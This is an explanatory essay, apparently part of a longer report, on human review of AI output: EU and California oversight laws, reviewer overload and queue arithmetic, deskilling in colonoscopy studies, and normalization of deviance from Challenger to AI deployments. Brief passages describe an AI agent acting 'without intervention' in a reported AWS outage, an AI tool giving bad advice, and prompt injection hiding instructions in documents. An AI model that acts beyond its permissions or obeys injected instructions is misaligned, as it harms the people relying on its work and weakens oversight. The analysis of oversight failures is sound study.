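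Suing a vendor can be difficult, partly because evidence is hard to get. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with such problems of proof, but withdrew it in February 2025 and has not proposed a successor, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026).

### What laws require of the human

The oldest of the three main rules is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right has exceptions, for example when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can usually contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

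The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who approves everything. The researcher Ben Wagner named this "quasi-automation" in 2019, according to *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026). European data protection authorities had anticipated the problem, and their guidance requires meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

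Article 14 of the EU AI Act focuses more on what the overseer can do. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with sufficient authority.

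These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, the National Law Review reported in July. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already need safety approval. The bank's payment system probably falls outside both groups.

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, takes effect on July 1, 2027. It bars employers from using automated systems for certain purposes, such as inferring an employee's protected status, but requires human review only for decisions to discipline or fire employees. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision, and the employee then gets a written notice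 stating that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. If the human can't corroborate the decision, the employer may not use the system's output.

SB 947 specifies how to check an output in more detail than the EU laws do, but it demands less of the reviewer, who doesn't need any training, independence or authority. The reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data the system used. If a warehouse scanner wrongly records an employee as idle for two hours, a reviewer who compares the system's score with the scanner's record will find that they agree. The law also allows other evidence, such as interviews and personnel files, but the employer chooses which evidence to use.

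SmarterArticles doubts that SB 947 will change much. It cites a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system automatically generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied firing people automatically and said supervisors could override the system. Under SB 947, the ability to override would no longer be enough, and someone would have to corroborate the decision. In enforcement cases, the law also puts the burden of proof on the employer once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system. That gives employers a reason to record what their reviewers looked at.

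The penalty is only $500 per violation, though, and employees can't sue under the law themselves. The notice doesn't have to name the reviewer. It certifies that a check took place, the second of the three things a signature can mean, but doesn't identify who will answer for the result.

### Do oversight duties legitimize bad systems?

The policy researcher Ben Green (2021) thinks rules like these can do harm. After surveying 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies nonetheless make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human in charge, and they let the agency and the vendor escape responsibility when something goes wrong.

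Some of the evidence comes from Green's own experiments. In 2019, Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Even when participants saw an algorithm's risk score, their predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and they judged the score's accuracy poorly. The participants weren't judges, so the result may not carry over directly to courtrooms. But it fits the experiments on complacency, in which training and experience didn't reliably help.

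One reply is that human oversight serves purposes besides accuracy. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) mentions dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and notes that people are more likely to trust a system if they hear that a human is involved. The point about trust supports Green's case as much as it weakens it, because the extra trust is unearned if the human rarely catches errors.

A better reply is that Green's evidence is mainly about catching errors in a stream of cases, which is a different job from correcting one error after a complaint. A loan officer who approves 200 automated refusals a week may never notice that the system has mixed up two people with the same name. But if one of them calls, the officer can look into the case and reverse the refusal. Even if people are bad at catching errors, applicants still need someone with the power to correct the ones they report.

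Green's first criticism can also be too broad. In the trade-credit experiment, lenders who could adjust a machine's score got better results than those who couldn't. Whether people improve the results seems to depend on what information they have that the system lacks, how much time they have and whether they gain from a wrong answer. Legislators can't determine this in advance for every workplace.

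Green's own proposal partly allows for this. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This would move responsibility from the person reviewing the algorithm's output to the people who chose the system. However, the proposal was written for governments, and a private bank or warehouse has no comparable public process.

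The proposal is also open to Power's objection. An agency could write a persuasive justification, and the public could approve it, without anyone finding out how many errors the reviewers catch in practice. Neither the EU rules nor SB 947 explicitly requires an organization to measure how many they catch.

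## When output outgrows the people able to check it

How much an organization can review depends on how many people can check the work, how many hours they have for it and how skilled they are. Even an employee as competent as the law requires can't properly check a form in 90 seconds. AI systems can multiply the work within weeks, while hiring a reviewer takes months and training one may take years.

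### Minutes per item and time in the queue

Suppose a bank employee spends six hours a day reviewing AI-drafted loan reports, and a proper check takes 12 minutes. The employee can properly check 30 reports a day. If 90 arrive each day, the employee has to skip 60 of them, spend only 4 minutes on each, or let a backlog build up.

Reports start to pile up before the employee runs out of time. They arrive unevenly and some take longer than others, so a queue can form on a busy morning even if the day's total is manageable. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, which has one reviewer, random arrivals and variable review times, the average wait is:

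average wait = average review time × load ÷ (1 − load)

Load is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up. At 80 percent load, a report waits 4 review times on average, or 48 minutes. At 95 percent, it waits 19 review times, or 3 hours and 48 minutes. The number of reports has grown by less than a fifth, from 24 a day to between 28 and 29, but the wait is nearly five times as long. At 100 percent, the queue grows without limit. A manager who sees only a modest rise in volume may be surprised by the sudden delays.

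If two reviewers share one queue, the average waits at those loads fall to about 1.8 and 9.3 review times. But this works only if either reviewer can handle any report, which isn't the case at a bank with only one expert on farm loans.

The model also assumes that reviewers never hurry. Real reviewers can keep the queue short by spending less time on each item, and then the delays that would have warned a manager don't appear. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours allotted to each application. After being promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The examiners had presumably not become worse at their jobs, so the lost time is the likelier cause.

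### Work that arrives unchecked

Much of the extra checking falls on colleagues who never agreed to be reviewers. Researchers at Stanford's Social Media Lab and the coaching company BetterUp use the word "workslop" for AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but does little to advance the task (Fortune, 2025). In their September 2025 survey of over 1,000 US desk workers, 40 percent believed they had received workslop in the past month, and 53 percent admitted that some of the work they sent might be workslop, according to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*.

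Recipients estimated that each instance took them 1 hour and 51 minutes to deal with. That was only about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work, so most of the time was work shifted from the sender to the recipient. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee and over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000, figures that agree only if the $186 applies to the 40 percent who receive workslop. If the estimate counts the full 1 hour and 51 minutes, the company's net loss would be less than a fifth of that amount, provided that senders made good use of the time they saved.

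The transfer matters more for review capacity than the net loss does. Among managers, 54 percent reported receiving workslop, compared with 38.5 percent of other employees, and managers' time is often harder to replace.

In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9 percent) also complained of having to verify, shorten or redo what colleagues had sent. Some had asked a colleague a question and received an AI system's answer, which they could have requested themselves. One respondent hated receiving AI-generated content with a note asking the reader to verify it, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" Such a note is honest, but the recipient still has to do the checking.

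When senders didn't explain how they had handled the AI output, recipients looked for signs of human attention and lost trust in the sender if they found none. Their distrust may often have been justified. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66 percent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it, though the figure doesn't show how often this happens.

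Expert reviewers get the largest share of this work. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang, describes these reviewers' situation in New Zealand in 2026, based on an industry panel and conversations with organizations. Some employees now use AI to write proposals and reports on subjects they know little about, then send them to an expert for a "sanity check". A 50-page report may take 15 to 30 minutes to generate and hours to correct. Tate and Yang say a document's creator used to do about 80 percent of the work and its reviewer 20 percent, but that these shares have now reversed.

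The reversal doesn't by itself give reviewers more work. If a report once took 80 hours to write and 20 to review, and AI cuts the writing to 5 hours, the reviewer's share of the time rises to 80 percent, but the review still takes 20 hours. The problem is volume, because the writer can now produce 16 reports in the time one used to take. Reviewers told Tate and Yang that they sometimes have to "let it go". The article doesn't report how many reviewers said this or how often it happens, so it is better evidence of how overload works than of how common it is.

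### Surveys of correction time

Three software companies have published estimates of how much time people spend correcting AI output: Workday in *Beyond Productivity*, Glean in *The hidden work of making AI usable*, and Zapier in a survey described in ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’*.

| Sponsor and what it sells | Who answered | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
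| Workday: personnel and finance software | 3,200 leaders and employees at organizations with revenue of at least $100 million | Fixing poor AI output from others takes up the equivalent of 37 percent of the time AI saves |
| Glean: AI systems for workplaces | 6,000 people in the US, UK and Australia who work mostly on computers | 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, against 11 hours saved |
| Zapier, via ITPro: automation software | More than 1,100 US enterprise AI users | 4.5 hours a week revising, correcting and redoing AI output |

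The figures measure different things. Workday left out the time people spend reviewing their own AI drafts, and the time they spend carefully reviewing a colleague's draft and finding nothing wrong. Glean's 6.4 hours include 2.3 hours of giving the AI background information, which isn't review, and 3.9 hours of supervising and debugging its output.

The sponsors also have something to gain. Glean's largest category, supplying context, is a problem its own product is meant to reduce. Workday recommends more spending on skills and redesigned jobs, which its software helps companies manage.

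Survey respondents may also misjudge their own time. Paul Leonardi, a co-author of the Glean study, said in the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* that most people don't realize how long they spend working on the tools. Workday asked for ranges and used the midpoints, which adds more error.

Official US figures suggest that the companies' respondents are unusual or optimistic. In *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), the U.S. Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. A quarter answered less than one hour and 31 percent answered one to two. A careful answer would already subtract the time spent on corrections. The equivalent net saving for Glean's respondents would be 4.6 hours, more than double what most of the Census Bureau's respondents reported. But Glean surveyed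 only people who work mostly on computers, so part of the gap may be real.

A larger problem is that none of the companies measured how many errors people caught. A team that spends six hours a week on corrections may have a bad AI system or careful reviewers, and a team that spends none may have an excellent system or no one checking. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), points out that people usually know when they have finished making something, but can't tell whether they have found every error. The hours people report may therefore depend more on how much time they had than on how much checking the work needed.

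### When volume stays above capacity

Naito argues that human review becomes nominal when the work persistently exceeds the time available. Approvals continue at the usual rate, but few of them reflect a proper examination. The condition for substantive review is:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

*V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs, and *C* is the total reviewer time available. The bank employee with 90 loan reports needs 90 × 12 = 1,080 minutes to review them all but has only 360, enough for a third of them.

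Naito assumes that hiring and training add a fixed amount of capacity each year, whereas the work can grow by a percentage. If the bank's reviewers are at 80 percent load and the work grows by 30 percent a year, they will reach their limit in about 10 months. If the bank hires enough people each year to add 10 percent of today's capacity, they will reach it in about 16 months. Even doubling the staff at once would delay the limit by only 2.6 years.

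The arithmetic is sound, so the argument depends on whether the work keeps growing that way. Naito reports that patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure, and that researchers who adopted language models posted 24 to 89 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. But one month's surge isn't a trend, and a researcher's output may jump only once, when they start writing with AI. A one-time increase can still overwhelm reviewers, though an organization can eventually hire enough people to catch up.

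Naito also restricts the argument to work where errors can do severe harm, no mechanical check can establish whether the output is correct, people or organizations are held responsible for errors, and anyone may submit as much as they like. Patent offices and scientific journals meet these conditions. Most workplaces don't meet the last one. A bank's customers, for example, won't have more suppliers to pay just because payment forms are easier to fill in.

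Reports, slide decks and code have no such natural limit, but managers can still decide how much to produce. The software company's technology chief, who set a goal of doubling merged pull requests, could have based the goal on how many the company's reviewers were able to read. Tate and Yang quote a senior manager at a multinational who wants to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. If that team's output stays the same and everyone reviews, each remaining engineer will have four times as much to check. Overload in these firms comes largely from management targets.

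Naito proposes that reviewers spend a fixed number of hours on review, give each item the time it needs and leave the rest in the queue. The queue might become very long, but managers can notice that more easily than they can notice reviewers becoming less careful. Naito has tested the proposal only in a simulation with assumed growth rates, so how well it would work in practice is unknown.

### Automating the checks

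Naito argues that AI checkers, which could review more output than people can read, also make mistakes, so somebody has to verify their verdicts. If another AI system does this, its verdicts need verifying too, and the task eventually falls to an accountable person with limited time.

This reply is too strong, because a bank can learn how good a checker is without verifying every verdict. It can test the checker on several hundred forms with known answers, which takes the same work whether the checker then reads 1,000 forms or 100,000. The bank has to repeat the test after each model update. But firms almost never measure how well people check, and people can do much worse than an AI checker, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

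Naito is right that the accountability remains. A test can show that a checker misses about 2 percent of errors, but not which ones, so the person who signs will be answerable for some errors that nobody has looked at. A checker built on the same model that wrote the output may also miss the same errors.

How much checking a firm can automate depends on the work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that programs can verify the output of agents that write software, and that errors in it surface quickly. A qualified practitioner has to assess legal work, and a long-range plan has no known right answer to compare it with.

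Many jobs contain both kinds of checking. An ordinary program can compare an account number with the supplier's file and give the same answer every time, so the bank doesn't need AI for that. Someone still has to judge whether the customer really sent the email. Automation can therefore save a lot of review time, but it leaves the reviewer with the hardest questions.

### Bainbridge on losing practice

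The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants where computers had taken over from human operators. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. Operators then have to watch a system that usually works and take over when it fails in an unfamiliar way. This takes more skill than the routine work did, but operators kept up their skill by doing the work that was automated.

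Bainbridge also suspected that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Later operators would never have had that practice.

The argument applies better to some kinds of review than to others. Anyone can compare two account numbers without having filled in a payment form, but someone who has never written a loan report will find it much harder to judge whether one has left out an important risk. Researchers can test the argument in medicine, because hospitals record how well doctors perform with the software off.

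### The colonoscopy studies

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines procedures done without this software at four Polish centers, in the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

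They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 percent) before they had the software and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Other explanations remain possible because the study was observational. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, mentions seasonal variation, trends over time and changes in the mix of patients. The mix could easily have changed, because once the centers had the software, doctors used it in only some procedures. If they tended to use it for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, there would have been fewer adenomas to find in the remaining patients.

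Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 procedures. The endoscopists may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks and kept waiting when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI reduces how actively doctors look around during a colonoscopy. A doctor might drop such a habit as soon as someone points it out, but would need retraining to recover a lost skill.

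*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the study, suggests a more favorable interpretation. Doctors who can rely on software to spot growths may put their effort into other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. This shift would be harmful only when the software is unavailable or wrong. The detection figures can't show whether the endoscopists improved at anything else.

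Two of the study's researchers told GI & Hepatology News, in an article also carried by The Hospitalist, that the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior" because it appeared in several centers and among most endoscopists. The research team was more cautious in its published reply to the letters, saying it had designed the study to generate hypotheses. The team added that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit.

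A later Norwegian study did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) counted the colonoscopies in which 13 endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. The study covered 5,013 procedures, done before the endoscopists used the software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it.

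| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced group's results after removal are compatible with a true rate of roughly 23 to 31 percent. A decline as steep as the Polish one would have lowered the rate to about 22 percent, just outside that range, but a smaller decline is still possible.

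The Norwegian study has the stronger design because it was planned in advance and the software was off for everyone in the last phase, so nobody could choose which patients went without it. But the endoscopists had agreed to take part in research on their own performance and may have been more careful than usual. The study also left out polyps under 5 millimeters, so it would have missed a decline in detecting only those. Together, the two studies give some reason to worry about doctors' habits but little evidence that experienced doctors quickly lose their skill.

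### Where future reviewers get their practice

The inexperienced endoscopists in Norway found more polyps with the software, but kept no clear benefit after it was removed. Their rate was 31.9 percent before the software and 36.3 percent after its removal, but the difference almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each procedure. The result is uncertain because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

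Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Doctors who had trained with computer-aided detection later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so two or three talented trainees could have produced the difference.

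In both studies, the trainees still guided the camera and examined the bowel themselves. A junior office worker who asks a language model for a finished report may skip most of the work that teaches the job. In Glean's survey from December 2025 to January 2026, 41 percent of workers said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they couldn't explain if asked. People who can't explain a report probably haven't learned much from producing it, and they would be poorly prepared to review someone else's.

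Managers may have a similar problem. The University of Bath reports that researchers led by Dirk Lindebaum call it "epistemic de-skilling" and expect it mainly when managers under time pressure use AI as a shortcut. They think AI could instead improve managers' judgment if managers know they will have to justify their decisions. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often either happens.

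Some juniors don't get the chance to learn. Tate and Yang report that junior staff are losing their jobs or not being hired while the experts are overloaded. If the experts resign, less experienced colleagues may replace them and approve AI output more readily. Tate and Yang give no figures for this, and companies may have other reasons for hiring fewer juniors.

A shortage of reviewers could take years to become visible. Suppose a bank has 20 expert reviewers, loses two a year and needs five years to train a replacement. If it stops hiring juniors in 2027, those already in training will fill the gaps until 2032, and the bank will have saved five years of junior salaries with no apparent harm. If it notices the problem in 2032 and starts hiring again, the first new reviewers will be ready in 2037, when only ten reviewers will be left. It could recruit experts from other banks in the meantime,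 unless those banks have also stopped training juniors.

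## How exceptions become normal and how incidents tighten the rules

A bank that runs short of reviewers is more likely to make exceptions to a check than to abolish it. Often someone skips the check once for a good reason, nothing goes wrong, and the next exception needs less of a reason. An accident can reverse this, at least for a while, because managers tend to add checks soon after one.

### The Challenger O-rings

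The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber rings called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

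The designers had expected no damage to the O-rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They looked for an explanation and later ran tests in which rings with deeper damage still sealed. On that basis NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, formally accepted the risk. The shuttle flew again and came back safely. Some erosion now counted as normal, and engineers judged the next damaged ring against the damage they had already accepted rather than against the original design.

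Each decision went only slightly further than the one before, so nobody had to approve the full change. On one flight before the Challenger accident, hot gas eroded an O-ring a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, objected that the design allowed for no erosion at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

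The same thing could happen at the bank. Suppose the rule is to hold any payment whose account number differs from the one in the supplier's file. The first exception is a number with an extra space. The next is a number without a branch code, which is only a little worse than an extra space. A year later the second employee approves a number that the supplier used before changing banks, because it is "close enough to the kind we usually let through".

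The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in the forecast cold. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how "a no-go below 53°F" softened into the view that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness", which is hard to disagree with but sets no limit. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) says the burden of proof had also reversed, so that those urging caution had to show that a launch was unsafe, whereas engineers had once had to show that it was safe.

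Vaughan concluded that the people involved mostly followed the rules. They documented the erosion, reviewed it and signed the required forms. The Challenger case therefore differs from that of a clerk who quietly stops phoning customers, although people now use the same term for both. An auditor looking for missing paperwork might catch the clerk but would have found little wrong at NASA.

### Practical drift

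At NASA, managers reviewed each exception. In 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Many of the exceptions involved in that accident had never had a joint review. Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational researcher, studied the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He calls the underlying process practical drift, in which each unit's practice slowly moves away from the written procedure.

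The procedures were written for units that needed to coordinate closely, but on most days they didn't. The helicopter crews often flew into the zone before the fighters had swept it, and they stayed on a different radio frequency. The controllers in a radar plane were used to not following helicopters closely. These habits made each unit's ordinary work easier, but they became dangerous on the day the units needed to coordinate, because each still expected the others to roughly follow the procedures.

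An AI system gives a workplace more opportunities for this. Suppose the bank's payments team stops opening the supplier's file because the system compares the account numbers. Meanwhile, the IT team turns that comparison off at busy times because it is slow and they believe an employee still opens the file. Each team's shortcut is reasonable given what it believes about the other. But on a busy afternoon nobody compares the numbers, and the officer who releases the money thinks two checks have taken place.

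Telling either team to follow its own procedure more strictly would help, but someone who looks at both teams can see the fault more easily. Normalization at NASA might have stopped if someone had compared the latest decision with the first one, whereas catching practical drift requires comparing what different teams are doing now.

### Failures that don't come back

Skipping a check usually causes no problem. If 1 form in 100 has a wrong account number, an employee who skips the check 69 times has about an even chance that all 69 forms were right (0.99^69 is about 0.5). By then the shortcut looks well tested, especially if suppliers take weeks to complain about missing payments.

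If output varies from run to run, a failure may disappear when somebody investigates it. Suppose a bank's system misreads a certain kind of invoice one time in ten. An employee notices a wrong number and runs the same invoice again. The second result will be correct nine times out of ten, and even three reruns will all be correct 73 percent of the time. The employee then dismisses the error as a glitch, although the system will misread about 20 of the next 200 invoices of that kind.

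The employee would need 29 reruns without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the error rate on that invoice is below one in ten. Few people will do that for a payment they have already corrected. Logging each failure and counting how many involve the same kind of invoice would be more useful, but someone who thinks the first failure was chance has no obvious reason to log it.

O-ring damage varied from flight to flight, a little like AI output varies from run to run, so a clean flight could make the last damaged ring look like an isolated problem. By contrast, the faulty server at Knight Capital would have failed the same test every time, and a fault that consistent is much harder to explain away once someone has found it.

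Sometimes the employee is right to blame chance. A system that meets an agreed error rate limit of 1 percent will still make mistakes, and treating each one as a crisis would bring the work to a halt. But the employee is wrong to treat one good rerun as evidence about the error rate.

### Applying Vaughan's idea to AI

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* that companies were treating unreliable model output as reliable. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they relax, and some skip human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks "temporary" shortcuts become the new baseline, until people forget why the safeguards existed.

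Rehberger was most worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Ordinary experience is an especially poor guide to this risk. The bank can learn something from a thousand harmless emails about how often its system misreads an email, but very little about what happens when a fraudster writes one to manipulate the system. Willison (2025), a software developer who linked to the essay, worried that people might not care without a headline-grabbing attack that did real economic harm.

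Rehberger's essay stretches the concept of normalization somewhat. Its examples include vendors that sell AI agents while warning that an attack on the agent could compromise the customer's computer. That may be reckless, but it is only normalization if the vendor once had a stricter standard and drifted away from it. If a company never checked its system's output, telling staff to return to the old rule won't help, because there wasn't one.

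Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea to the companies that develop AI. They draw on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and name four causes: pressure to produce, false assurance from earlier success, weakened independent oversight, and what Vaughan called structural secrecy. Structural secrecy means that the division of labor keeps information about dangers from the people who could act on it, even when no one is hiding anything. At the bank, the officer doesn't know that the IT team has turned off the comparison, because they work in different departments.

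### The problem of hindsight

Every workplace adapts its rules. When an accident follows, investigators trace the decisions that led to it, and those decisions look like a steady slide. A hospital ward may have dozens of workarounds that save time and never hurt anyone, but these don't get written about. We can't say how dangerous adaptation is without knowing how many similar adaptations ended well.

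Barkett and colleagues accept much of this objection. They say their cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure, and they concede that the full evidence exists only after the disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in every industry it covered, including healthcare and rail. That finding is weaker support than it sounds, because researchers who look for workarounds in a large organization will nearly always find some.

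They do offer a partial test. An organization that is learning can be expected to change its rules when it gets new information about safety, while one that is normalizing deviance can be expected to change them when competition or workload increases. Suppose the bank stops phoning customers about suppliers it has paid for five years. This looks like learning if the bank first reviewed a year of those calls and found that none had exposed a fraud, but like normalization if it stopped in the week when the number of forms doubled.

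The test won't always separate the two, since a bank may get good results for a new model in the same month that it cuts staff. But the bank can apply the test before anything goes wrong if it records when and why it made each exception. The growth in Claude Code users' standing permissions would be easier to interpret if each rule had a recorded reason.

### Amazon's disputed approval rule

Failures can also make rules stricter. The best-known recent example is Amazon, although the company denies the most widely reported part of it.

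In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI had caused a service interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, the previous December. A senior employee told the newspaper that there had been two such outages, and that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention", according to The Stack. The employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon replied that there had been only one, that it affected a single tool for tracking costs in one region, and that the cause was a user's misconfigured access controls. But it also said that it had since added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". (Production is the live system that customers use.)

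In early March, Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to The Decoder, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes. Amazon already had code review, but a rule specifically for AI output was new.

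Amazon called the reports of new approval requirements false. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) also reports that Amazon said junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) presents the opposing evidence. The Financial Times had seen two versions of the briefing note, and someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. CNBC obtained documents in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site.

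The accounts can be reconciled. The retail division could have planned extra friction for critical systems without requiring sign-off for everyone who uses AI, and managers may have discussed a sign-off rule that they never introduced. The division probably did plan more scrutiny of risky changes, but the sign-off rule is unproven, so it is not an established example of a company tightening review. The peer review that followed the December outage is a better example because Amazon itself announced it.

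Amazon's statement that the March incident was "unrelated to AI" is also hard to reconcile with its own description of an engineer following an AI tool's bad advice. Amazon argues that the real fault lay in systems that let one person's error spread too far. That is a reasonable view of what needed fixing, because a senior engineer reviewing the change might not have known that the advice behind it came from an old wiki page. A limit on how much one change can affect would have helped no matter who was at fault.

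### Whether the stricter review lasted

There is little public evidence on this. Amazon announced the peer review in its February statement but didn't give results, and a rule can stay in force for years after people stop following it closely.

Some of Amazon's engineering leaders have since questioned both human review and the usual ways of measuring it. In June, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register that human review of AI "isn't necessarily the gold standard" (The Next Web, 2026). Brandwine's argument relies partly on the normalization of deviance. In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), Brandwine says that "humans are not terribly consistent". The experiments on complacency support this, but Amazon sells AI agents and also has a commercial reason to say it.

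Amazon's October memo to its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), says it is best to judge engineers by long-term outcomes. Because those outcomes arrive late and are hard to isolate, some teams had counted AI usage, code changes or reviews instead. The memo calls these measures deeply flawed and warns that they could do harm if they became targets, but it also says they correlate well with the results that matter.

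A target for the number of reviews would be particularly awkward after an outage, because an engineer who approves ten changes in an hour would score higher than one who spends the hour finding a serious fault in a single change. So a company can keep its peer review rule but weaken it by how it rewards reviewers.

### Certificates in US courts

Courts have also tried special rules for AI. In May 2023, soon after lawyers in Manhattan cited cases invented by ChatGPT, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal district court in northern Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft their filings or that a person had checked whatever it wrote.

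In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, proposed a similar rule for its own cases. Many lawyers objected that existing rules already made them responsible for what they signed, and in June 2024 the court decided not to adopt it. The objection has some merit, because a certificate adds a second signature to a document that already has one and gives the lawyer no new way to find a false citation. But it does remind the lawyer of a specific danger just before filing. Sullivan & Cromwell's experience suggests that written rules alone are not enough, since its lawyers had a detailed AI policy and didn't follow it.

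### Kentucky's judges go back to their old habits

In the cases so far, people came to rely on a system or an exception until a failure made someone intervene. Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, were supposed to take a statistical tool into account, but it influenced them less and less over a few years.

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether they must post bail. A 2011 Kentucky law made a risk assessment a mandatory part of this decision. The tool estimated how likely the defendant was to miss court or be arrested again, but the judge still made the final decision. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than one million of the state's criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018).

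The law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and rose more among people the tool rated as low or moderate risk. The small increase in total releases is compatible with this because many of those people would otherwise have posted bail and gone home.

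By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared, leaving less than 6.5 points. "Judges were going back to their prior ways", Stevenson told The Intercept. A researcher at a Kentucky policy center also noticed that judges were overriding the tool.

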